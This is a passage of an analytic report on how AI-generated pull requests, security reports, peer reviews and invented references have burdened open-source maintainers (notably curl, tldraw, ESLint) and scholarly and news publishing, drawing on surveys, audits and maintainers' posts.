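tldraw, which makes a drawing canvas that programmers can build into their own software, went further in January 2026 and began closing all outside pull requests automatically. Its founder explained why in Ruiz (2026), *Stay away from my trash!*. Many of the pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and tldraw had merged some. Then Ruiz noticed that their authors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed the contributor agreement, and had opened dozens of similar requests elsewhere.

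Some of the trouble began with Ruiz's own AI. He used a command that turned a hurried note about a bug into a full issue, but the AI sometimes invented the bug or proposed a useless solution. Outsiders then gave these issues to their own AI agents, which wrote patches for problems that didn't exist. Ruiz would have checked whether an issue made sense before working on it, but the contributors weren't in a position to judge that.

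Asterisk's maintainers see little use in contributors who only relay a model's answers. Ruiz has no objection to generated code and expects tldraw's own team to use AI, but he argues that outside code in general has lost its value, since maintainers can easily generate their own. This claim is stronger than the argument from records, because on his view even a careful stranger's patch may not be worth reading. He would still welcome outsiders' bug reports, design ideas and discussion. His argument applies best to a company with paid staff, since a volunteer project also needs people to do the work.

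ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, decided to stop paying outside contributors but keep accepting their work. From 2022 its reward programme paid them for substantial contributions, including documentation and answers to users' questions. Payments totalled $24,680 in 2025 and $51,180 over the first four years. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) says that cost wasn't the reason for ending the programme in November 2026. The team was still happy to receive AI-generated contributions but didn't want to pay for them, since the programme was meant to reward people for taking the time to learn how ESLint works.

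That meant finding out who had used AI. ESLint asked contributors to disclose it, and some did. The team then tried to tell generated pull requests from handwritten ones, which became harder as models improved. Finally, people the post calls "AI monitors" began accusing contributors in public comments and private messages, and searching the monthly payment reports for suspects. The team was tired of investigating and stopped the payments. Outsiders can still submit code, so the decision isn't strictly gating, but it is good evidence that a project may struggle to treat people differently according to whether they used AI.

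### Endorsement at arXiv

arXiv has used a form of endorsement since 2004. Before submitting to a field for the first time, an author needs the system's approval or that of an established author in the field. An endorser is supposed to check that the work belongs there, but doesn't have to verify that it is correct, so an endorsed paper is not a reviewed one.

For years, arXiv often approved new submitters automatically if they had an email address from a university or research institute. Since January 2026, they have needed both an institutional address and earlier authorship of an arXiv paper in the same field, or else a personal endorsement from an established author. Doctoral students can usually ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but independent researchers may have to ask strangers, who have little reason to read the paper and some reason to fear endorsing a bad one.

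arXiv's computer science section also limits what people may submit. Since 31 October 2025 it has required review articles, which survey other research, and position papers, which argue for a view, to have passed peer review at a journal or conference first. Authors must supply proof, and review at a conference workshop usually doesn't count. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and that generative AI had made such papers quick to write. Moderators had always accepted these two types at their discretion, so arXiv described the change as a new practice and not a new policy.

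This rule applies equally to a famous professor and a first-time author, and doesn't require moderators to guess who used AI (arXiv has separate penalties for unchecked generated text). The disadvantage is that a position paper about an urgent question may have to wait months for a journal.

### What practitioners say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues asked open-source practitioners which remedies they favoured. They first interviewed 11 maintainers, recruited through their own contacts and further introductions, and drew 11 remedies from what the maintainers had tried, considered or rejected. They then surveyed practitioners from their professional networks and from 294 popular projects. The 229 people who gave valid answers rated how likely they were to adopt each remedy in their own projects. The researchers used the interviews to estimate how much effort each remedy would take.

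| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated quality checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Ask contributors to show that they understand the work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
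| Flag risky submissions using signs such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Verify identity or require endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Identity and endorsement ranked second to last in the survey. This may be only weak evidence against Vouch, because the question combined two different things, proof that a contributor is a real person and a recommendation from a trusted member. More respondents would adopt such a rule than refuse it, and 32% were neutral. Milder measures had much more support. Most respondents would ask newcomers for a plan or permission first, and most would use account age or similar signs to decide which submissions need a closer look. The survey didn't ask about caps on open pull requests.

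The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that respondents preferred remedies that took less work. The four high-effort remedies were the only ones to score below 50%. A project that already runs automated tests can tighten them in an afternoon, while somebody has to answer every request for an endorsement. The survey recorded the stated intentions of people who chose to respond, and it can't establish which remedies work.

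### Newcomers and future maintainers

An account's age is a poor measure of the person who uses it, because it makes an experienced engineer who joined GitHub yesterday look like a spammer and a spammer with a ten-year-old account look established. People can also build up a record with bad intentions. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people were creating realistic GitHub profiles to attack software later. GitHub concedes that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors most, and says this is why its controls are optional.

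Defenders can reply that an age rule like GitHub's only exempts older accounts from a cap, so a new account can still send a pull request or two. The note-taking project Joplin, which was short of reviewers, adopted a much stricter rule. It announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that it would accept pull requests only from long-term contributors and close newcomers' without review. Somebody who had contributed for the past year replied to ask whether that was long enough.

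A closed project also loses people who might have maintained it later. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap". Contributors take a long time to become regulars, so a project that stops admitting them can look healthy for years while it runs out of future maintainers. ESLint says its payments introduced it to many people who later joined the team and are still on it. ESLint doesn't yet know whether contributors who rely on AI will become as committed.

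Ruiz's own history is a good argument for keeping some way for outsiders to contribute. As a stranger, he once sent new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool, whose maintainers closed the request and told him to discuss the idea first. He worked through the design with them and eventually got his arrowheads merged. Ruiz concludes that the discussion mattered more than the code, and tldraw still welcomes discussion. But Excalidraw's rule also let him finish the contribution himself, so a project that wants future maintainers would do better to copy that rule than tldraw's. It would also have to keep its issues open to outsiders so that newcomers could start the discussion there.

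Hashimoto's system can work in much the same way if maintainers endorse people after a sensible conversation, without requiring earlier merged work. But someone has to take the time for that conversation. If newcomers let a chatbot write their introductions, maintainers will face the same problem at that stage, though an introduction takes less time to read than a patch.

### When a trusted account does the damage

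A person or group using the name Jia Tan contributed to the compression library xz for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and then released versions containing a back door. Vouch would probably have admitted Jia Tan early on, and the evidence available then would have justified it. Chiang also cites Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program whose malicious releases came from trusted developers' accounts. He concludes that closing projects to outsiders reduces the volume of submissions but does not solve the problem of trust, and that projects need more reviewers and tighter control over who can publish releases.

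Some projects say they limit who may submit code to protect against attackers. Documenso, which makes a tool for signing documents, accepts outside code only from a small group of people it invites. Its *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) cites worsening attacks through shared software as the reason. This policy may stop a stranger from slipping in harmful code, but it offers no protection if an attacker takes over an invited person's account.

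A cap can limit that damage slightly. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, set a limit of 20 open pull requests per user for GRASS, a mapping program, and exempted nobody, partly so that a hijacked account couldn't flood the project. However, GitHub's cap doesn't apply to accounts that can change the code directly, which are the ones an attacker would most want.

The best defence of gating is that it was meant to work alongside review, not replace it. An endorsement in Vouch lets someone submit a pull request for consideration, but not merge it or publish a release. Gating might also make an attack like the one on xz harder. Jia Tan gained control partly by helping an overworked maintainer whom other accounts were pressing to share the job. A maintainer with fewer careless patches to read needs less help and has more time to check what trusted people send.

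## Whether poor quality or sheer volume does the damage in open source

Maintainers complain both that AI-generated submissions are bad and that there are too many of them. The two problems usually occur together, so it is hard to know which does more harm. An exception was curl, where security reports got much worse in 2025 and then improved sharply in spring 2026. The reports kept arriving faster even as they improved, and the maintainers ended up more overworked than before.

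### How curl's security reports got worse

About one in six security reports to curl used to identify a real flaw. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30, according to *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) account of a talk by Stenberg. Finding a flaw to report had once taken hours, but an AI model could write a report in minutes and make the flaw sound as severe as the sender wanted. curl's bug bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg suspected that this was why senders called every flaw critical.

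One report from May 2025 described a supposed attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It included a demonstration and a log from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. The log was made up, and the function identified as the cause didn't exist in curl. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some senders, who could open new accounts, and shamed others in public, which helped only a little. In one week in December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, a company that handles security reports for other organisations, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* that good reports arrived that week too,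 some of them by email, so the HackerOne figures alone make the week look slightly worse than it was.

AI was also finding real flaws by then. Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of his posts about AI, describes a report that Google's Big Sleep team sent in August 2025, the first he had seen that apparently used AI to find a real vulnerability in curl. A month later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible faults, most of them found with an AI analyser called ZeroPath. The curl team merged about 50 fixes from that list. Stenberg explained the contrast by saying that people who didn't verify what AI told them sent nonsense, while a clever person with a good tool could do very good work.

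### Better reports, more work

curl closed its bounty programme on 1 February 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Three days later, Stenberg posted that ending the payments might not make much difference. By the end of the month the flood had "dried out substantially", according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, but he couldn't rule out that senders just hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub turned out to suit the project badly, partly because the team couldn't publish rejected reports there or label them as slop. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

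The reports that followed were much better. In late April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at or above the level before AI. More of the rest described ordinary bugs, which were still worth fixing. Almost every report involved AI, and Stenberg didn't care that the senders still rarely mentioned which tool they had used.

They also arrived about twice as fast as in 2025 and four to five times as fast as in 2024, as Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, reported in May. Combining these rates gives a rough comparison, scaled so that 2025 has 100 reports:

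| | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | All other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40–50 | 6–8 | 34–42 |
| 2025 | 100 | 3–5 | 95–97 |
| Spring 2026 | 200 | 30–32 | 168–170 |

The share of good reports recovered completely, yet the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities still rose by about three-quarters. Confirmed vulnerabilities rose at least sixfold, and each one makes more work than a rejected report because somebody has to write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code, explain it to the public and keep the reporter informed.

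Assessing a single report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to the slides for Stenberg's (2026) October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. In an example quoted in the slides from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting through them would have cost $128,000 in engineering time, not including any fixes.

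By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The team then took July off. According to a notice in the security section of Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, any flaw found by someone without a paid support contract would have to wait until 3 August. Stenberg conceded that attackers would probably stay active during the break.

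Large numbers of reports kept coming in after the break. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* that curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release in mid-October. In his next letter, he wrote that about ten new reports a day then came in for several days.

The curl team responded by no longer keeping minor flaws secret. It grades flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and since 26 October it has handled the two lower grades in public. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly found to fall below high. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that outsiders would help to assess reports and catch mistakes in fixes before a release, though he didn't expect the work per report to shrink. He also admitted that the change would put users at more risk by giving attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, and he saw no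 way to avoid this. The team had never taken that risk in response to invented reports, and did so only after most reports had become accurate.

Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but he still had to deal with them because other organisations can add a real vulnerability to the public register if curl refuses to.

### A scan that found 45 vulnerabilities or five

At the end of October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans important open-source code. On 5 November Anthropic sent 45 findings, all of which it described as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts:

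| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The incorrect finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing, which is an excellent result for a bug search. Only five were vulnerabilities, however, so the findings were poor as a list of vulnerabilities.

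The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15 to 16% from the spring, because curl had since raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability. The stricter requirements may also partly explain the high share of ordinary bugs, which had averaged about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

Many of the faults were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Eleven were still unfixed two weeks later. Stenberg wrote that the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* that another 25 arrived in early December, all low severity, and that curl postponed them until after its next release.

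These findings make it harder to separate the damage done by poor quality from the damage done by volume. A report can be accurate and still not justify an afternoon's work, and a few dozen such reports can delay more important work. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people at least to explain a problem briefly in their own words, rather than paste in a massive generated explanation.

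When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other people saw the same trend, developers from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had seen the trend were probably the most likely to answer.

Report quality didn't improve for everyone at once. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* quotes maintainers who were receiving AI-written reports that lacked enough detail, from people who couldn't answer questions about them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now got hundreds at once, and that each took two to eight hours to handle. A hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours. A volunteer with one free eight-hour day a week would need at least 25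 weeks to handle them, even if every one were excellent.

### Pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop

The best count for pull requests comes from Raskin and colleagues, who searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for titles and labels containing words such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

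There were only a few of these pull requests a month until autumn 2025, then 50 in October. The monthly count reached 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and stayed nearly as high in June and July. Projects closed 97.9% of the pull requests without merging them, half of those within about six hours, and merged only 11.

Maintainers who label a pull request as slop have usually already decided to reject it, so the high rejection rate is weak evidence about generated code in general. For the same reason, it can't be fairly compared with an older study of 291 projects, from before AI coding tools, in which about 85% of pull requests were merged. The quick closures are more informative. The typical flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files and drew a single comment, so most of them probably took maintainers little time.

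The search found flagged pull requests in only 76 of the 10,000 projects in the sample, and half of those 76 had fewer than five in two years. Two projects received about 42% of the total. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. The maintainers of both had reason to feel overwhelmed. Click doesn't allow generative AI at all, so some of its rejected pull requests may have contained good code.

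The count is a lower bound, because the search missed projects that use other words, close bad submissions without comment or delete them. Seven of the flagged pull requests disappeared from GitHub before the researchers could read them. The steep growth is less certain, because "slop" became a popular word in 2025 and maintainers may have started using it for the kind of submission they already rejected. They may also have applied it to clumsy work by human beginners, since only about one author in seven had disclosed using AI.

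Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed these pull requests. Some had several reasons. The most common were:

| Reason a maintainer gave | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| The change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change had no value for the project | 92 |
| It broke other contribution rules | 88 |
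| The author's profile | 82 |
| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| It lacked evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix was incorrect | 64 |
| It didn't build | 42 |

In another 439 cases, the maintainer gave no reason. The researchers write that this was true of most of the pull requests, but 439 is only about a quarter of the total. The figures are therefore a better guide to which reasons were common than to their exact shares. Most of the unexplained rejections came from Transformers and Click, as one would expect from maintainers who had already given their reasons dozens of times.

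Complaints about the work itself clearly outnumber complaints about duplicates, so poor quality was a problem here. But 117 pull requests counted as slop only because a maintainer thought they looked AI-generated, and the label doesn't show how many of those were good.

### A forecast for 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues analysed more than 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 294 widely used projects to find out whether pull requests in general had changed, not just labelled ones. They fitted a statistical model to weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 to estimate each measure's usual level and variation, then used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. They treated the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of the surge in AI use. "Recurring contributors" below are people who submitted to a project more than once.

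| Difference from the forecast for 2025 | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

These are all relative changes. For one-time contributors, the share of pull requests merged was about nine percentage points below a forecast of roughly 50%. The overall fall of 1.06% is about one percentage point.

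Together, the projects received an estimated 520 more pull requests a week than forecast. Only about 25 of those came from one-time contributors, even though maintainers complain most about strangers who send one patch and never return. Nearly all the rest came from recurring contributors, who can include a project's own maintainers and paid staff. At Kibana, a data tool from Elastic, the weekly average rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 is equal to about a third of the total excess, although the forecast may have allowed for some of it.

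In 2025, people whom maintainers already knew sent most of the extra contributions. Strangers sent only slightly more than expected, but maintainers rejected far more of what they sent.

The merge rate figures are inconsistent, because the rate fell further in both groups than it did overall. The overall change should lie between the changes in the two groups unless the balance between them shifts a lot, and here both grew at about the same pace. The researchers forecast each measure separately, so the results did not have to agree. The directions of the changes are therefore more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

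Afroz and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had happened in January 2024. A sound method should show no effect at a date when nothing special happened. The test showed none for pull requests, but it did show one for issues, so people's use of issues was already changing before 2025. The researchers therefore treat their results for issues with more caution.

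Passing the placebo test doesn't show that AI caused the change in pull requests, though AI is one of several plausible causes. The model only compares 2025 with its forecast, so the estimated effect includes anything else that was new that year, such as growth in GitHub's membership or a company's decision to hire more programmers. Many people had also used AI throughout the two years that the model treats as normal, which could hide part of its influence. The researchers didn't know who had used AI, and they had no similar group of projects unaffected by it for comparison. They reasonably chose a whole calendar year because use of AI spread gradually and any exact start date would have been arbitrary.

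The data also stop in December 2025, before flagged pull requests peaked and before curl's security reports improved.

### Why security reports improved while flagged pull requests rose

The two trends may not conflict. curl's figures give the share of reports that were real, while Raskin and colleagues counted rejected pull requests without knowing how many good ones arrived. If people sent three times as many pull requests and the bad share fell by half, the number of bad ones would still rise by 50%. The trends also come from different projects.

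If the difference is real, money is an obvious possible explanation. The invented reports sent to curl stopped within weeks of the last payment, while people who send careless pull requests still have something to gain. In a Reddit thread that Afroz and colleagues collected, one user said there was an "incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes" in a difficult job market.

But curl changed its reporting site at the same time as it stopped paying, and a developer in the audience at Stenberg's talk said that a project that had never offered a bounty had seen a 600% increase in such reports. Money also doesn't explain why, after curl returned to HackerOne, people sent it more unpaid reports than ever, most of them good. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent reports on the chance of getting $10,000, but it can't have made anyone better at finding flaws.

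Better tools can explain that. Stenberg wrote in May that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws, and a general advance in the models would explain why so many projects noticed the change in the same few months. But that advance should also have improved pull requests, and flagged ones became far more common that spring. AI may have improved more at finding faults than at fixing them. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

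How easily a sender can check the work probably matters most. AI tools can now write a small program that triggers the reported flaw, a task that Stenberg says used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job. A reporter who runs that program and sees nothing happen knows the claim is doubtful before sending it. The maintainer can run it too, so an invented debugger log wouldn't convince them for long. Someone who sends a pull request can run the project's tests, but those don't show whether the maintainers want the change. In the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, maintainers said much more often that a change was pointless or made no sense than that it failed to build.

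This explanation also fits the mistakes that remain in security reports. A program can demonstrate that curl crashes, but somebody has to judge whether an attacker could use the crash to cause harm. In Anthropic's scan, the reported crashes were nearly always real, but the claims that an attacker could exploit them were usually wrong. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about.

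This evidence is observational, and curl has unusually thorough tests and an experienced security team. A project with neither might still struggle to tell an accurate report from an invented one.

More pull requests from strangers can also be good for a project. Early in October, Stenberg said in his slides that the flood hadn't reached curl's pull requests. Within three weeks he was complaining that their number had risen steeply and their quality was uneven, and curl lowered its cap on open pull requests. A month later he was much happier. In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) reported that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Only fourteen people had had at least ten changes merged that year, and five of them were newcomers.

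Many of the new contributors clearly had help from AI, and Stenberg thinks it made them more confident as well as helping them write code. He attributes the growth in contributors partly to the decision to handle minor flaws in public, which let newcomers see more problems to work on. He spends more time reviewing their changes, but he welcomes the larger team. This growth suggests that generated code does not only drive careful newcomers away.

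### What users see

Neither Raskin and colleagues nor Afroz and colleagues asked the people who install the software what they think of it. Users may also mistakenly lose trust in software when its count of published vulnerabilities rises. curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release and had 19 more ready for December, so a casual observer might conclude that the code was getting worse. Most of those flaws were minor, and curl's users are safer now that the team has found and fixed them.

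Serious flaws still turn up. In May, Stenberg wrote that the latest one rated high dated from October 2023. By November, Anthropic had found another, according to Stenberg (2026) in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. In October, he had also explained how one bug could, given a long run of bad luck, let an attacker run their own code on a user's machine. He expected half his readers to call this overstated and half to call it underrated, but he got little response. Users may have trusted the team to deal with the bug, or they may never have heard about it.

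Most curl users could hardly have reacted anyway. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, whose owners never chose it and can't easily remove it. But he says that the customers who pay for support wouldn't do so without the project's record on quality, so their departure would be a much clearer sign of lost trust.

There is even less evidence about software written largely by AI, and curl can't provide any because its maintainers approve every change themselves. The supporters who threatened to abandon Servo when it considered relaxing its AI ban clearly cared how the code was made, but they were objecting to a plan rather than to a program that had failed them. Users of curl may soon have a real choice, because people have used AI to rewrite it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Switching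 to one of those versions, or returning to the original after a security failure, would show users' trust in a way that having curl in their televisions does not.

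## What undisclosed generated text has done to journals and newspapers

Readers can look up a paper's references, and people quoted in a newspaper know whether they said those words, whereas users of curl can hardly tell whether its code is getting better or worse. Invented references and quotations are therefore the clearest evidence of harm from unchecked generated text. They don't show how much generated text is in print, because such text can also be accurate. Researchers estimate that total separately.

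### Estimating the share of generated text

Early estimates of AI use in papers relied on words that AI models use unusually often. For *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied more than 15 million paper abstracts. They projected how often each word would appear in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, then compared this with the actual figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, but it is too rare to reveal much about the total number written with AI. The share of abstracts containing the more common word "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that AI had helped with at least 4.5% of all abstracts.

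Events can also change scientists' vocabulary. The use of words such as "lockdown" rose even more steeply during the Covid pandemic, but nearly all of those words described subject matter. The words that became more common in 2024 were nearly all stylistic, and a new disease would not explain why researchers used "underscores" eleven times as often.

Kobak and colleagues raised their estimate for 2024 to 13.5% by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. This is a minimum, since AI can write an abstract without using any of those words. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the marker word one AI model used most, a Korean word for "in particular", appeared in only 47% of the abstracts the model wrote. A count based on that word alone would miss more than half of the model's abstracts.

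Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a collection of writing as a mixture of two kinds of text. They measured word frequencies in text from before ChatGPT and in text they had an AI model write, then looked for the mixture that best matched the new collection. With only one word, the calculation would be:

*α* = (*f* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*)

Here *α* is the share of AI text, and *f*, *h* and *a* are how often the word appears in the new collection, in human text and in AI text. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in the new collection, the AI share is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. Liang and colleagues used many words at once and estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

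Neither method identifies which texts are generated, so neither can lead to an accusation against a particular author. Both also depend on AI models continuing to produce the same patterns, and people can easily delete telltale words such as "delves".

In the newest estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.5% estimate, which came from abstracts, because full papers have much more room for such signs. It also doesn't mean that AI wrote most of those papers, since a researcher who had a chatbot polish the English in their own paper could leave the same signs. Such a paper wouldn't count as generated material in this report.

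The largest recent count of AI-generated peer reviews comes from Pangram Labs, a company that makes a detector. In November 2025 it analysed all 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and classified 21% as fully generated. It classified only about 1% of the 19,490 papers under review as fully generated, though 9% were more than half generated. Reviewers were apparently much more willing than authors to have AI do all the writing. A generated review might still contain the reviewer's own judgement, since some people write notes and ask a chatbot to expand them. But Liang and colleagues had found more AI text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and in those by reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors afterwards, which suggests that many were also putting less effort into the reviewing itself.

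*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), by Jenna Russell and colleagues, covers 186,000 online articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. Pangram's detector flagged about 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, at papers with certain owners, and in articles about weather and technology. The researchers checked some of the flagged articles by hand, and hardly any disclosed AI use. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about a tenth of the flagged articles would be mistakes, and the share would fall to about 8%.

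Russell and colleagues also analysed 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain generated text as news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged pieces carried the bylines of prominent public figures.

In a further check, articles flagged as generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as articles classified as human-written. AI may not explain the whole difference, because a local paper that uses AI because it has lost most of its staff probably also has fewer editors to catch human mistakes. Readers get less accurate articles either way, and another editor would do more to fix that than a label saying "written with AI".

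### References to papers that don't exist

A chatbot without a search tool usually composes references from patterns in its training data instead of looking them up, as Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library explains. It can therefore put a plausible title beside the name of a real scientist and a real journal. Tay also cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied and pasted references, in a format that writing software can read, without checking them.

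Fabricated references often contain real details. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to his own work whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, didn't lead to the preprint. A reader who only recognised Cabanac's name would not have noticed these errors.

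A commentary published in *PNAS*, a leading American journal, on 29 September 2025 had just over a dozen references, and most of them appeared in no public database. The authors had started with real papers, which they had listed by their numbers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references and submitted the result without checking it, according to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？* ("Who Is to Blame?"), an article from a Chinese science publication. They had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal's rules forbid. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026.

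An AI model can introduce errors when formatting references, even though the job involves no scientific judgement. Converting a number into a reference means looking it up, and a model that doesn't do this can only guess. Any of the authors could have found the problem by clicking a few of the links.

*The Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high school student in May 2026, after an investigation found that the student had used AI to find and understand references and hadn't verified them. The journal also found signs that somebody had manipulated the peer review. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in one of its education journals because the journal's editors, who wrote it, couldn't account for several fake references, as mentioned alongside Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

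Two large audits show how common invented references have become, but their totals are very different. Maxim Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free online archive, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

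| Year of publication | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The automated system was right about 91% of the references it flagged, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. About 360 of the 4,046 may therefore be genuine, but errors on that scale can't explain a tenfold rise. The audit also doesn't prove that AI invented all the fake ones, because *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes.

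The second audit produced a much higher estimate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central. A small share of titles had always been impossible to find because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase since AI models came into wide use. By August 2025, these additional untraceable titles made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

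PubMed Central's 0.27% is about one reference in 370. The sampled papers had about 51 references each, so that is about one invented reference for every seven papers, compared with the *Lancet* audit's one affected paper in several hundred. The main reason for the difference is probably that the *Lancet* audit could verify only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million out of 126 million, so it missed invented references without one. Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, because the excess it measures could include anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022. They consider their estimate a minimum and report that it held up under several checks. The true figure is still uncertain, but both audits found a steep increase from mid-2024.

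*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study, manually checked 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and could confirm that 30 were invented. At the field's main conference, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but they don't depend on an automated count. Most of the 464 references could not be confirmed as invented, which shows why an editor shouldn't reject a paper just because software can't find one of its references.

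Both audits suggest that many people are responsible, rather than a few dishonest ones. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Zhao and colleagues also found small numbers spread across many papers, more often in fields that used more AI. The authors tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, and may have been less able to spot an unfamiliar title in their own field.

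arXiv's moderators reject manuscripts with invented references more often than others, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references still get through. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Peer reviewers apparently seldom look up the sources a paper cites.

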